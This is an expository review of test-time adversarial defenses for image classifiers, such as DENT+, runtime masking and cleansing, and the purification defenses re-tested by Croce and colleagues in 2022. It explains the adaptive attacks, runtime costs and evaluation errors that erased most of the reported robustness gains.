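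### A simple attack was enough

Chen and colleagues tested DENT+ in its original settings on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using seven adversarially trained models from RobustBench. They also ran plain PGD as a transfer attack, which amounts to stopping the fixed-point attack after its first step. To produce confident mistakes, they ran PGD on the static model 14 times per image, for 100 steps each. Five runs started from different random points and pushed toward any wrong class, and the other nine each targeted a different wrong class. They kept the version with the highest probability for any single wrong class.

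The table gives accuracy, in percent, under attack at a budget of 8/255. Each model is named after the first author on the paper that introduced it.

| Static model | Static model alone, AutoAttack | DENT+, AutoAttack run on the defense | DENT+, AutoAttack transferred | DENT+, high-confidence PGD transferred | DENT+, batches sorted by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu 2020 | 58.0 | 78.8 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 50.3 |
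| Carmon 2019 | 57.3 | 80.1 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 51.8 |
| Sehwag 2020 | 54.9 | 76.5 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Wang 2020 | 53.6 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Hendrycks 2019 | 51.8 | 77.2 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 48.1 |
| Wong 2020 | 42.4 | 69.7 | 48.9 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Ding 2020 | 39.7 | 62.8 | 44.8 | 39.9 | 35.0 |

DENT+ appeared to add an average of 23 points when AutoAttack ran on the defense, as in the original evaluation. Under the transferred PGD attack, it added an average of 1.4 points and at most 2.4. For the Carmon model, the gain fell from 22.8 points to 1.1.

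This attack needed only the static model and the knowledge that DENT+ reinforces confident predictions, and it never ran the defense. The fixed-point and greedy attacks, which do simulate the defense, changed the results by less than a point, so attackers could ignore the two-level problem when attacking DENT+.

The two-class example suggests why confidence matters. If the wrong label already leads by a wide margin, lowering the entropy only widens it. AutoAttack's transferred images had often only narrowly crossed the decision boundary, and DENT+ could still return some of them to the correct side, which is probably why it kept a gain of about six points against them.

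Even the remaining 1.4-point gain may not be real. The static models were tested against the full AutoAttack suite, while DENT+ was tested on images from a PGD attack on a different model, so the comparison still favored the defense. Also, with 1,000 test images, each point is only ten more correct answers.

### Batches in an order the attacker chooses

In all these tests, batches arrived in their natural order. But an attacker who supplies the images can decide which ones arrive together. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues let the attacker collect up to 256 images, perturb them, sort them by true label and send them in batches of 128. The last column of the table gives the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks caused this way.

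All seven models did 2.5 to 7.7 points worse with DENT+ than without it. The order of the images does not affect a static model, so DENT+ had introduced a new weakness.

The likely cause is the extra term in DENT+ that rewards spreading predictions evenly across classes. When 256 images from ten classes are sorted and split in two, each batch contains only about half the classes. Correct predictions would use only those classes, but the term pushes the model to use all ten. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

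They describe the result as completely breaking DENT. That is too strong, because DENT still classified about half the images correctly on the better models, although that accuracy came from the underlying static models. The attack also goes beyond the rules that Wang and colleagues had set, under which the attacker perturbs a fixed test set and can't choose the inputs. Whether the attack is realistic depends on who fills the batches. An online service that groups requests from many strangers would be harder to manipulate than one that accepts a whole batch from a single user. Later researchers exploited the same dependence on the batch in ordinary test-time adaptation by poisoning batches.

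### Runtime masking and cleansing

Before DENT, Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020) proposed adapting much more of the model in *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, by fine-tuning the whole network for each test image on similar images with known labels.

An attack can spoil the selection of training images if the defense picks only those most similar to the input. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the network mistook an attacked picture of an automobile for a truck, so the nearest neighbors were mostly trucks, and training on them would have reinforced the mistake. Wu and colleagues therefore prepared adversarial versions of the training images in advance, with their correct labels, and included them in the search. The 1,024 nearest neighbors then came from many classes. Training on these was supposed to make the network unlearn the patterns that the attacker exploits, a process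 they called cleansing. The masking in the name was deliberate gradient masking, since the network changes just before it classifies the image.

The defense raised the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier under PGD from 6.7% to 87.5%, but those attacks targeted the network as it was before any adaptation. Wu and colleagues then built a stronger attack against the network as it was after adapting to all the earlier inputs, and accuracy fell to 14.9%. They considered this attack impractical because the attacker would have to see every input sent to the system and insert the next one before anyone else did. The defense also delayed each prediction by about a second on CIFAR-10 and by 20 to 40 seconds on ImageNet.

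Chen and colleagues' attacker simulated the adaptation without seeing the defender's random choices or current weights. Their greedy attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with the defense to 8.0%, compared with 94.2% under AutoAttack transferred from the static model. An adversarially trained classifier scored 39.6% with the defense, below the 44.3% it scored as a static model.

Simulating the defense was essential here, unlike with DENT+, and it mattered even more for RMC+, an extended version that keeps updating its stock of adversarial images. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, tested RMC+ on an ordinary classifier under the strong access assumptions. RMC+ kept 75.1% accuracy under the attack that Wu's group had devised and 60.7% under the fixed-point attack, so it would have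 seemed successful had testing stopped there, but it kept only 4.8% under the greedy attack.

### Retraining with fresh randomness

Chen and colleagues found that one defense, transductive adversarial training, held up better. The defender waits for a set of test images, then adversarially trains a new network from scratch with new random choices, such as the initial weights. The attacker knows the whole procedure but can't know the resulting network, because the defender trains it only after the attacker has submitted the images.

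To attack it, they trained ten networks in the same way and used the greedy attack to find perturbations that fooled all of them. They then trained another network and tested whether the perturbations fooled it too. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.1%, compared with 45.3% for a single adversarially trained network under AutoAttack. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 94.3%.

The gain seems to come from secrecy rather than from learning about the attack. Adversarial training needs correct labels, which test images lack, so the new network apparently learns only from the original training data. This defense is closer than DENT to Goodfellow's idea of a moving target, because the defender replaces something the attacker needs to know.

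For each set of test images, the CIFAR-10 version made 110 passes through the 50,000 training images, with a ten-step attack on half of each training batch. This took tens of millions of gradient computations, or thousands per test image even when spread over the benchmark's full test set of 10,000. The method is practical only for a user who can collect a very large batch and wait for the answers.

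An earlier variant from the same group did use the test images. It also trained a new network for each test set, and the network was trained to represent attacked training images and test images similarly. Chen and colleagues reported 53.5% on CIFAR-10 with this method and 41.1% with adversarial training alone, and they warned that the method requires a lot of computation. Since the later method achieved a substantial gain without matching these representations, the fresh randomness from training a new network may account for much of the earlier gain too.

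In the same paper, Chen and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for learning at test time. In principle, such a defense can never be worse than the best fixed model, because the defender can ignore the test images. They also proved that it can be much better. For any ε between 0 and 1/3, they constructed two-class problems in which every model fixed in advance has an error rate of at least (1 − ε)/2 under attack, while a model that learns from the test inputs has an error rate of at most ε. With ε = 0.1, these error rates are at least 45% and at most 10%, respectively. The theorem doesn't establish that image classification resembles these specially constructed problems.

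The evidence for the retraining defense is limited. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.1% under transferred AutoAttack, 59.1% under transferred PGD and 54.1% under the greedy attack, so each stronger attack reduced the gain. An attacker who trained more than ten networks, or used a better way to make perturbations transfer, might reduce it further. No independent re-test appears to have followed.

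## The 2022 re-test of nine defenses: design, overall result and cost

Chen and colleagues had concentrated on defenses that change the model. Croce and colleagues published a wider test in July 2022 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They attacked nine recent defenses for image classifiers, chosen to represent the range of designs, using methods tailored to each one.

The six researchers included likely skeptics of adaptive defenses as well as someone who had developed one. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein had built AutoAttack, and Sven Gowal had led work on some of the strongest static models of the time. Evan Shelhamer had developed DENT, an adaptive defense, with Wang and colleagues a year earlier.

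### Rules of the test

The attacker had full white-box access, including to everything the defense computes after it receives the image. Most of the comparison used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and samples of 1,000 images, because attacking a slow defense on all 10,000 test images takes too long.

The sample of 1,000 images limits the precision of the results. If a defense's true accuracy under some attack is 60%, its accuracy on a random sample of this size will typically be off by about 1.5 points. Comparing a defense with its static model on the same images is more precise, because only the images on which the two differ affect the result. For example, if a defense corrects 20 of the static model's errors but misclassifies 30 images that the static model gets right, the net loss is one point, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. A one-point difference in either direction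 is therefore weak evidence, but a 30-point difference is far larger than sampling error would explain.

One defense had a smaller budget of 2/255, so neither its "reported" accuracy nor its re-tested accuracy is comparable with results at 8/255. The "reported" figure of 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues, who reproduced the original evaluation.

### Four building blocks

Besides separating input purification from model adaptation, Croce and colleagues sorted the defenses by four building blocks, which a defense may combine:

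- An iterative algorithm, usually a short optimization run for every input.
- An auxiliary network, which guides the changes but doesn't itself classify the image.
- Randomness, such as noise added before purification.
- External data, meaning images other than the one to be classified. (Runtime masking and cleansing, which was not in the study, used its stored training images in this way.)

The blocks matter to a tester because each requires a different change to the attack. An iterative algorithm may require BPDA, randomness may require EOT, and an auxiliary network is another model the attacker may have to fool.

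Four of the nine defenses show how the building blocks fit together. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) adds a hedge defense to adversarially trained classifiers. It starts from a random point near the input and takes 20 steps that raise the loss for all classes at once. The true class is expected to resist these steps better than the false ones because training has protected it. The defense needs no auxiliary network.

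Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021), in *AID-Purifier*, trained a small network that uses the outputs of two layers of an already trained classifier to estimate whether an image has been attacked. The defense then alters the image's pixels to lower that estimate.

The other two started from classifiers without adversarial training. *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) proposed self-supervised online adversarial purification (SOAP), which changes the image until the network does better on a task that needs no label. In the version with the best results, the task is to give matching predictions for the image and for a flipped and cropped copy. *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) proposed adaptive denoising purification (ADP), which uses three of the blocks. ADP adds random noise to the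 image, removes it in steps with a separate network trained for denoising, and averages the classifier's predictions over ten such runs.

### Reported and re-tested gains

In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, none of the five defenses built on robust static models improved on those models. The four built on weak static models improved on theirs by 3.7 to 33.7 points, but all four stayed far below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

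The developers' results and the re-tested gains for the four defenses just described compare as follows. Accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and gains are in percentage points.

| Defense | Static model, developers' tests | With the defense, developers' tests | Reported gain | Re-tested gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge defense | 63.22 | 65.70 | 2.5 | none |
| AID-Purifier | 51.64 | 52.65 | 1.0 | none |
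| SOAP | 0.00 | 51.02 | 51.0 | 3.7 |
| ADP | 0.00 | 69.71 | 69.7 | 33.7 |

The developers' columns give the lowest accuracy they found, often not the one they advertised. For the hedge defense, Wu and colleagues reported 72.66% in their abstract. That was a larger classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 66.16% without the defense. The 65.70% in the table comes from a smaller model and counts the defense as failing on an image if any of nine attacks succeeds. Under AutoAttack alone, the smaller model scored 70.07%. The developers' own tests had therefore removed much of the apparent gain before anyone outside the group re-tested the defense.

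SOAP's 51.02% was the lowest of four results and came from a one-step attack, while a 20-step attack left 51.42%. The difference is small, but Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack beating a many-step one as a warning sign. Yoon and colleagues tested their defense more thoroughly, using BPDA with 100 steps and averaging over 15 noisy copies of the image at each step. Their defense also had the largest gain in the re-test.

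ADP's gain of 33.7 points is real robustness, since the undefended classifier had none, but it still compares poorly with adversarial training. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, about ten points more than ADP, and needs only a single pass. By Yoon and colleagues' own figures, ADP lowered clean accuracy from 95.80% to 86.14%, slightly below the 87.3% of Mądry and colleagues' model.

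The comparison for the five defenses on robust models is stricter, and I think more informative for anyone deciding whether to use one.

Each of those classifiers would have been at least as accurate under attack, and faster to run, without the defense. The one exception was on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers outside the main comparison, where one of the five defenses improved its static model.

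### What a prediction costs

Croce and colleagues also measured inference time. The nine defenses took between 2 and 518 times as long as their static models. SOAP was the slowest, and AID-Purifier took 40 times as long as its static model.

Most of this time goes into repeated passes through a network. A forward pass computes a prediction, and a backward pass computes a gradient. A static model needs one forward pass per image. The defenses need more passes, as the algorithms of three of them show.

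The hedge defense makes one forward and one backward pass in each of its *K* steps, then a final forward pass to classify the result:

$$2K + 1 = 41 \quad \text{for } K = 20$$

SOAP's best version handles two copies of the image at each step, which makes four passes, and it takes five steps. It also has to decide how far it may change the image. It does so by repeating the purification with a range of limits and keeping the smallest one that gives the lowest loss. Checking that loss takes two more forward passes per limit, so with *m* limits the total is

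$$m\,(5 \times 4 + 2) + 1 = 22m + 1$$

Trying 20 limits would take 441 passes. The search over limits, more than the purification itself, makes SOAP so slow.

ADP needs no backward passes, because its denoising network directly outputs the direction in which to move the image. But it evaluates that network twice per step, the second time to choose the step size, and does this in ten separate runs. With *T* steps per run, the total is

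$$10\,(2T + 1) = 20T + 10$$

At ten steps per run, this takes 200 passes through the denoising network and 10 through the classifier. The networks are similar in size, with 29.7 million and 36.5 million parameters. Doing the ten runs in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

These counts only approximate running time, since a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward one and ADP can stop a run early.

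The developers had described the added computation quite differently. Shi and colleagues called SOAP's extra computation at test time "practically negligible per sample". Hwang and colleagues presented AID-Purifier as light, and it was much faster than PixelDefend, taking 0.59 seconds per CIFAR-10 image against 40.54. Yoon and colleagues likewise compared ADP with earlier purifiers that typically needed more than 1,000 steps. None of these comparisons shows how much slower the classifier becomes.

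Shi and colleagues had a better argument about training time, since SOAP avoids the extra computation of adversarial training. But purification has to run for every prediction, whereas training happens only once. As a rough example, adversarial training with a ten-step attack adds 20 passes per image, or 100 million passes over 100 rounds through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A defense that takes 518 times as long as the static model adds the equivalent of 517 passes per prediction, so it adds as much computation as it avoided in training after about 193,000 predictions, a number a busy online service could reach in a day.

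Wu and colleagues also justified the hedge defense's extra computation by arguing that it requires only as much as an attack. That comparison would be fair if every image came from an attacker, but the defender can't tell which images are attacked and has to run all 20 steps on the harmless ones too.

### How far the results reach

The study consists of case studies of nine defenses picked for variety, so its results can't be used to estimate what share of all test-time defenses would fail. All nine defenses classify images, so the results are weak evidence about defenses for other kinds of data.

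Croce and colleagues had to reimplement some of the defenses, and they ran one with its batch size reduced to 50. A reimplementation can miss a detail that made the original work, and a smaller batch could weaken a defense that uses the other images in the batch.

The attacks are less of a worry. If the testers ran a defense faithfully, a better attack could lower its score further but could not restore the robustness originally claimed. A better attack could also lower the static models' scores, which could turn a defense's small loss relative to them into a small gain, although they had already been tested with attacks designed for static models.

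Croce and colleagues called their results disappointing but still considered defenses that adapt at test time "a promising avenue of research", and they gave recommendations for testing them. The gains on weak classifiers give that view some support, since they show that computation at test time can add robustness where there was none. After the study, it was still an open question whether it can add any to a classifier that is already robust.

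## Five defenses added to robust classifiers

Five of the nine defenses in the 2022 re-test start from a classifier that adversarial training has already made robust. Their developers reported gains of between 1 and 19 points over that classifier on CIFAR-10, but Croce and colleagues found no gain when they re-tested the defenses. The five defenses use different ideas, but their original tests had similar flaws. The developers answered the testers' questions, which makes it less likely that the testers misunderstood a defense. None of the five groups appears to have published a rebuttal.

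### Raising confidence in the current label

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, began with the observation that an attack lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label step by step. Their defense, the anti-adversary layer, takes steps in the opposite direction. Since the correct label is unknown at test time, the layer uses the label that the classifier currently prefers:

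$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(x+\zeta),\, \hat{y}(x)\big), \qquad \hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

Here *f* is the static classifier, *f_k(x)* is the probability it gives to class *k*, *ŷ(x)* is its label for the incoming image, and *L* is the cross-entropy loss. The layer approximates γ with two gradient steps, and the classifier then labels *x* + γ. Each step can move a pixel value by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 38 on the usual 0–255 scale, which is nearly five times the attacker's whole budget of 8.

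On five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of about 19 points. For the most robust of them, accuracy under attack rose from 60.53% to 79.21%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 88.25%.

The gain cannot be real, because making a classifier more confident in a label does not change the label. If an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", the layer increases the classifier's confidence in "dog". Apart from rare numerical accidents, the defended classifier mislabels an image exactly when the static one does. Yet the measured accuracy rose with the size of the layer's changes, from 68.57% with one step of 10/255 to 74.47% with one step of 0.15 and 79.21% with two such steps. Defense-GAN and DENT had also scored higher with more computation, but in those cases the extra steps could conceivably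 have helped.

Alfarra and colleagues offered a proof that certain attacks need more steps against the defended classifier and never succeed if the defender's step is at least as large as the attacker's. The proof adds the defender's step to the image the attacker is building. A real attacker keeps that image, and the defense alters only a copy of it before classification.

### How saturated confidence starves an attack

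A defense can block an attack without moving the decision boundary, as an invented two-class example shows. Let *z* be the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose the defense widens the lead of whichever class is ahead to at least 17. Neural networks usually run in single precision, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0000001. At *z* = 17, e^(−*z*) is about 0.00000004, so the computer rounds 1 + e^(−*z*) to 1 and gets a loss of 0.

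| Image | Static model: *z* | Static model: loss | Defended model: *z* | Defended model: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.127 | 20 | 0 |
| After a small change | 1.0 | 0.313 | 18 | 0 |
| Just short of the boundary | 0.1 | 0.644 | 17 | 0 |
| Just across the boundary | −0.1 | 0.744 | −17 | 17 |

On the static model, the loss rises with every improvement, so the attacker can tell which changes help, but on the defended model it stays at zero until the label has already flipped. The gradient is hardly more useful. Its size, 1/(1 + e^*z*), is 0.12 at *z* = 2 but 0.000000002 at *z* = 20, and a value that small can easily vanish during backpropagation. Square Attack needs no gradients, but it also compares the model's scores, which differ little.

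Saturation is probably not the whole explanation. The overall scale of the scores doesn't affect AutoAttack's second loss, yet the defended model kept 81.47% accuracy under the attack that uses that loss. Another likely cause is that the attack computes its gradient at the altered image, where pixel values may have moved by as much as 76. The most harmful direction there may be largely unrelated to the most harmful direction at the original image.

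Croce and colleagues avoided both problems with RayS, an attack that uses only the label the model returns. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the anti-adversary layer. When they ran APGD on the static model and transferred the adversarial examples to the defended one, accuracy was 63.7% on both.

Alfarra and colleagues had already conceded that any image that fools the static model also fools the defended one. They called attackers who exploit this the "least realistic" kind and gave more weight to attackers who can only query a commercial service. Against such attackers, they reported that the defense raised accuracy under Square Attack from 66.2% to 80.7%. But an attacker who receives scores can ignore them and use RayS, which lowers the defended model's accuracy about as much as Square Attack lowers the undefended model's.

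They did test two label-only attacks on 100 images. The static model kept 86% accuracy under one and 85% under the other, compared with 88% on clean images, so the attacks barely worked even without the defense. Croce and colleagues suspected a mistake in the setup or too few iterations.

### Transfer tests that sent clean images

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, changed the classifier's internal features instead of the image. They added a layer in which the features *z* evolve according to an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

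$$\frac{dz(t)}{dt} = f_\theta(z(t))$$

A numerical solver starts from the image's features, *z*(0), and follows the equation until a fixed time *T*. The final layer then classifies *z*(*T*). An equilibrium is a point where *f_θ* is zero, so features that start there stay there. At the stable equilibria that Kang and colleagues wanted, nearby features also move toward the equilibrium. In the simplest case, *dz/dt* = −(*z* − *z\**), the distance to the equilibrium *z\** is multiplied by e^(−*T*), so less than 1% of it remains at *T* = 5. A small perturbation should therefore die out.

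Training encourages this behavior through constraints. One keeps *f_θ* close to zero at the features of the training images, so that those features lie near equilibria. Others push each diagonal entry in the matrix of *f_θ*'s derivatives to be negative and larger in absolute value than the other entries in its row combined, which ensures that nearby features are pulled back. Kang and colleagues also fixed the final layer in advance, with the directions for different classes as far apart as possible, to leave room around each class's equilibria.

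The theory covers only small displacements of the features, and the constraints apply on average rather than to every image. A tiny change to the pixels can grow into a large change in the features before it reaches the ODE layer. If the features end up close to another class's equilibrium, the ODE will move them toward it and the image will be misclassified.

Kang and colleagues reported 57.76% accuracy with the added layer, compared with 53.69% for the static model under AutoAttack. They ran AutoAttack on the defended model and also tested it on the images AutoAttack had produced against the static model. This second test mistakenly included clean images, because AutoAttack returned the original image whenever it failed or the static model already misclassified that image.

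Of the 1,000 images in the re-test, the static model gets roughly 150 wrong before any attack, since it labels about 85% of clean images correctly. It still labels another 539 correctly after AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore leaves about 690 images unchanged and alters only about 310. The defended model scored 60.9% on this set, an apparent gain of seven points, but more than two thirds of the "attacked" images were clean. Many of the altered ones were probably only just misclassified, as in the transfer tests of DENT.

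Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD on every image, with 100 steps for each of three loss functions, and kept the altered versions even when they failed to fool the static model. The defended model's accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the static model's 53.9%. It got 522 images right, so it must have misclassified at least 17 of the 539 that the static model got right under attack. A test that uses the unaltered versions of those 539 images cannot detect these errors.

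A larger version of the defense followed the same pattern. Its static model scored 66.56%, and Kang and colleagues reported 71.28% with the ODE layer. Transferred APGD attacks reduced the defense's accuracy to 65.02%, or to 64.20% when AutoAttack's successes are also counted. None of the APGD attacks used the ODE layer, so an attack designed around it might reduce accuracy further.

The same error affected the tests of two other defenses, contrastive reversal and the hedge defense. The table shows percent accuracy under attack in the re-test. The third and fourth columns are for attacks transferred from the static model and differ mainly in what the tester submits when an attack fails.

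| Defense | Static model alone | Defended, clean image sent after a failed attack | Defended, altered image sent regardless | Defended, best attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Contrastive reversal | 59.4 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 58.4 |
| Hedge defense | 63.0 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 61.0 |

Correcting the error removed all of the neural ODE's gain. Contrastive reversal and the hedge defense kept gains of 4.5 and 2.9 points, and these disappeared only when the attack took the defense into account.

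### Contrastive reversal

An attack on a classifier also damages properties of the image that the attacker never aimed at. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, proposed to repair one such property in the hope of restoring the correct label too. Their defense looks for the change

$$r = \arg\min_{\|r\|_\infty \le 2\varepsilon}\; L_s(x + r)$$

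where *L_s* is a contrastive loss. It is low when cropped and recolored copies of the image have similar features and copies of other images have different ones. A small network, trained on clean images, computes these features from the classifier's last internal layer. The defense takes 40 steps and may change each pixel value by up to twice the attacker's budget.

Mao and colleagues found that attacks on the classifier usually raised the contrastive loss, which the defense could then try to lower. But even when the defense restored an image's correct label, it moved the image's features only about 10% closer to those of the clean image, on average.

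They argued that an attacker who knows about the defense is in a "lose-lose situation". Ignoring the defense lets it repair the image, while accounting for it means spending part of the perturbation budget on keeping the contrastive loss low. To test this, they maximized

$$L_c(x_a, y) - \lambda\, L_s(x_a)$$

where *x_a* is the attacked image, *L_c* is the classification loss and λ is the weight given to evading the defense. Larger values of λ reduced the defense's gain, sometimes to below zero, but also weakened the attack on the classifier. The attack did most damage at λ = 0, when it ignored the defense. Mao and colleagues took this to be the optimal attack and used it in their remaining experiments.

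But an attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the image after the defense has changed it, even if the contrastive loss was high beforehand. The trade-off came from how Mao and colleagues defined the attacker's goal, and their attack never ran the purification. They considered an attack that alternates between the two optimizations but set it aside because its gradients would be unstable. Unstable gradients are a reason to suspect obfuscated gradients and to look for a better approximation.

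Their results also contained a clue to the clean-image error. The static model that gave the best result with the defense scored 60.22% on its own under AutoAttack, 60.90% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works directly on the raw class scores, and 62.30% under 50-step PGD. Adding the defense raised these scores to 67.79%, 63.83% and 64.64%. AutoAttack went from the strongest of the three attacks to the weakest, and the claimed gain of more than 7.5 points was measured under AutoAttack, while the gain under each of the other two was less than three points.

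Mao and colleagues also proved that the defense raises an upper bound on accuracy under attack, but this does not guarantee that accuracy itself improves.

Croce and colleagues attacked the full defense using BPDA, with gradients averaged over 16 random runs. Accuracy fell to 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the static model. They concluded that the defense weakens the classifier, but a one-point difference on a sample this size is better read as no gain. Accuracy fell to 56.4% when they attacked a version with the random choices fixed, so some of the remaining robustness depended on the randomness.

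The main reservation about this result is that Croce and colleagues tested the defense with a smaller batch. The original defense takes its "other images" from a batch of 512, but they had to reduce this to 50 to fit the test on one graphics processor. Transferred attacks still gave nearly the same results as in the original paper (67.0% compared with 67.79%, and 63.9% compared with 63.83%), so the smaller batch probably did little harm.

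In the released code, the comparison images come from the batch that the attacker has altered. To test whether this gave the attacker an unfair advantage, Croce and colleagues wrote a version that used a separate set hidden from the attacker. This version did not improve on the static model, even under transferred attacks.

### The hedge defense

Wu and colleagues pointed out that raising the loss for all classes at once, as the hedge defense does, is equivalent to moving the prediction away from a uniform one, in which every class is equally likely:

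$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} L(f(x), c) = C \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(u,\, f(x)\big) + \text{constant}$$

Here *C* is the number of classes, *u* is the uniform prediction, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the classifier's prediction is from *u*. Like the anti-adversary layer, the hedge defense makes the classifier more certain, but it isn't tied to the current label, so the label can change.

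The idea came from an experiment with random noise. A classifier without adversarial training classified 0.04% of images correctly after an attack by FAB, the part of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest successful change. Adding random noise to the attacked images raised this to 84.37%. Accuracy on images attacked with PGD stayed at 0%, so noise mainly helped with images that had barely crossed the decision boundary. Wu and colleagues wanted a directed change that would also work against stronger attacks.

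The defense assumes that adversarial training protects the correct class. In a test of this assumption, attacks on whatever label an adversarially trained model currently gave changed 99% of the wrong labels but only 46% of the correct ones, and two thirds of the wrong labels became correct. This is weaker evidence for the assumption than it seems, because the images with correct labels had already withstood one attack.

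Their mathematical explanation doesn't quite match the defense either. It uses a two-class model in which each step lowers the sum of the two raw scores and so pushes attacked images back to the correct side. The actual defense raises the sum of the two cross-entropy losses. If *p* is the first class's probability and *z* its lead in score, the slope of this sum with respect to *z* is 2*p* − 1. Each small step therefore favors whichever class is already ahead, as entropy minimization does. With ten classes, several gradients combine, and a step can overturn a wrong label but isn't guaranteed to.

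In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues attacked the static models and then applied the defense to the resulting adversarial examples. They argued that a defense should not interfere while the attack is running, since this can weaken the attack considerably. They also argued that the defense does not obfuscate gradients, partly because a one-step attack left 68.21% accuracy while PGD left only 58.99%. But both attacks ran on the static model, whose gradients nobody doubted, so the comparison gives no information about the defended model's gradients.

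They did try one proper attack on the full defense, using a form of BPDA. It lowered one model's accuracy from 66.38% to 65.78%, still above the static model's 63.17%. Each gradient in this attack was noisy because it came from a single random starting point of the defense, and it served as an approximation for all 20 of the defense's steps.

Croce and colleagues changed both features. While computing the attack, they shortened the defense to five steps and averaged over four random starts. They then tested the resulting images on the full 20-step defense. They counted an image as misclassified if either this attack or one transferred from the static model succeeded. On the most robust of three classifiers, accuracy was 61.0% with the defense and 63.0% without it. On the second, it was 59.2% with and without the defense. On the third, it was 45.2% with the defense and 45.0% without it.

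The defense had no public code, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version. In the test that returned clean images, it scored 69.2%, close to the 70.07% Wu and colleagues reported, which suggests the reimplementation was faithful. Developers later adapted both the hedge defense and the anti-adversary layer to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

### AID-Purifier and its exception

AID-Purifier's small added network, called a discriminator, supplies the quantity that the defense minimizes:

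$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_d}\; D(x + \delta)$$

Here *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image has been attacked, and ε_d is the most the defense may change a pixel value (8/255 on CIFAR-10). To give the search a gradual path, Hwang and colleagues also trained the discriminator on mixtures of clean and attacked images. For example, an image halfway between the two has a target of 50%.

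Hwang and colleagues expected a gain because other researchers had found that a network can often distinguish attacked images from clean ones. But the defense optimizes the image to lower the discriminator's estimate, so a low estimate is no longer evidence that the image is clean. It may succeed in lowering the estimate without removing the attacker's change. Hwang and colleagues noted that the purified images need not resemble natural ones and presented this as an advantage over methods like PixelDefend.

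Most of their tests transferred attacks from the static model. They also tried an attack that raised the classification loss while lowering the discriminator's estimate. Mao and colleagues used the same compromise, and it has the same flaw here, because the attack didn't account for how purification would change the image. The attack did no better than ones that ignored the defense, which should have suggested that something was wrong with the attack.

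Croce and colleagues ran APGD with BPDA on the complete defense. The table gives the results in percent. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, and 12/255 for the house numbers in SVHN.

| Dataset | Static model alone | With AID-Purifier, transferred attack | With AID-Purifier, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 18.2 |
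| SVHN | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.1 |

The drops of 5.5 and 5.1 points on the first two datasets are much too large to be sampling error. The static models were tested with AutoAttack, which is generally stronger than APGD alone, so the comparison, if anything, favored the defense.

The exception was SVHN. APGD with 1,000 iterations and ten restarts lowered the defended model's accuracy further, to 25.0%, but this was still 14.5 points above the static model. The static model was unusually poor, though. Despite adversarial training, it labeled only 67.39% of clean images correctly. AID-Purifier raised that by 22 points, to 89.20%, so it was making up for some fault in the model other than vulnerability to attack.

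Croce and colleagues note that, without purification, ordinary adversarial training can produce an SVHN classifier with 86% clean accuracy and more than 40% accuracy under attack, which is far better than the purified model. Hwang and colleagues' own results also count against the purifier, which lowered clean accuracy from 94.98% to 93.04% on another adversarially trained SVHN model.

### How purification can lower robustness

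Purification can do harm because it changes every image, including those that the static model would have classified correctly under attack. An attacker can look for an image that the static model gets right but that the purifier pushes across the decision boundary:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L\big(f(x + \delta + r(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

Here *r* is the purifier's change, which depends on the image it receives. The classifier now receives an image altered by the sum of two changes, the one the attacker chooses directly and *r*, which the attacker can influence.

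If a pixel's original value is 100 and the attacker's budget is 8, the attacker can raise it to 108. AID-Purifier and the hedge defense may then move it by another 8, to 116, and contrastive reversal may move it by 16, to 124. Adversarial training prepared these classifiers only for values between 92 and 108. If the attacker can get the defense to move many pixels in a harmful direction, the effective budget is two or three times the nominal one.

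Wu and colleagues recognized part of this problem, warning that the defensive change cannot be arbitrarily large because adversarial training does not protect images far from the original. They also found that their defense corrected more labels than it spoiled, but they tested this with attacks that ignored the defense. An attacker who accounts for the defense can choose images that it will spoil and avoid those that it will correct.

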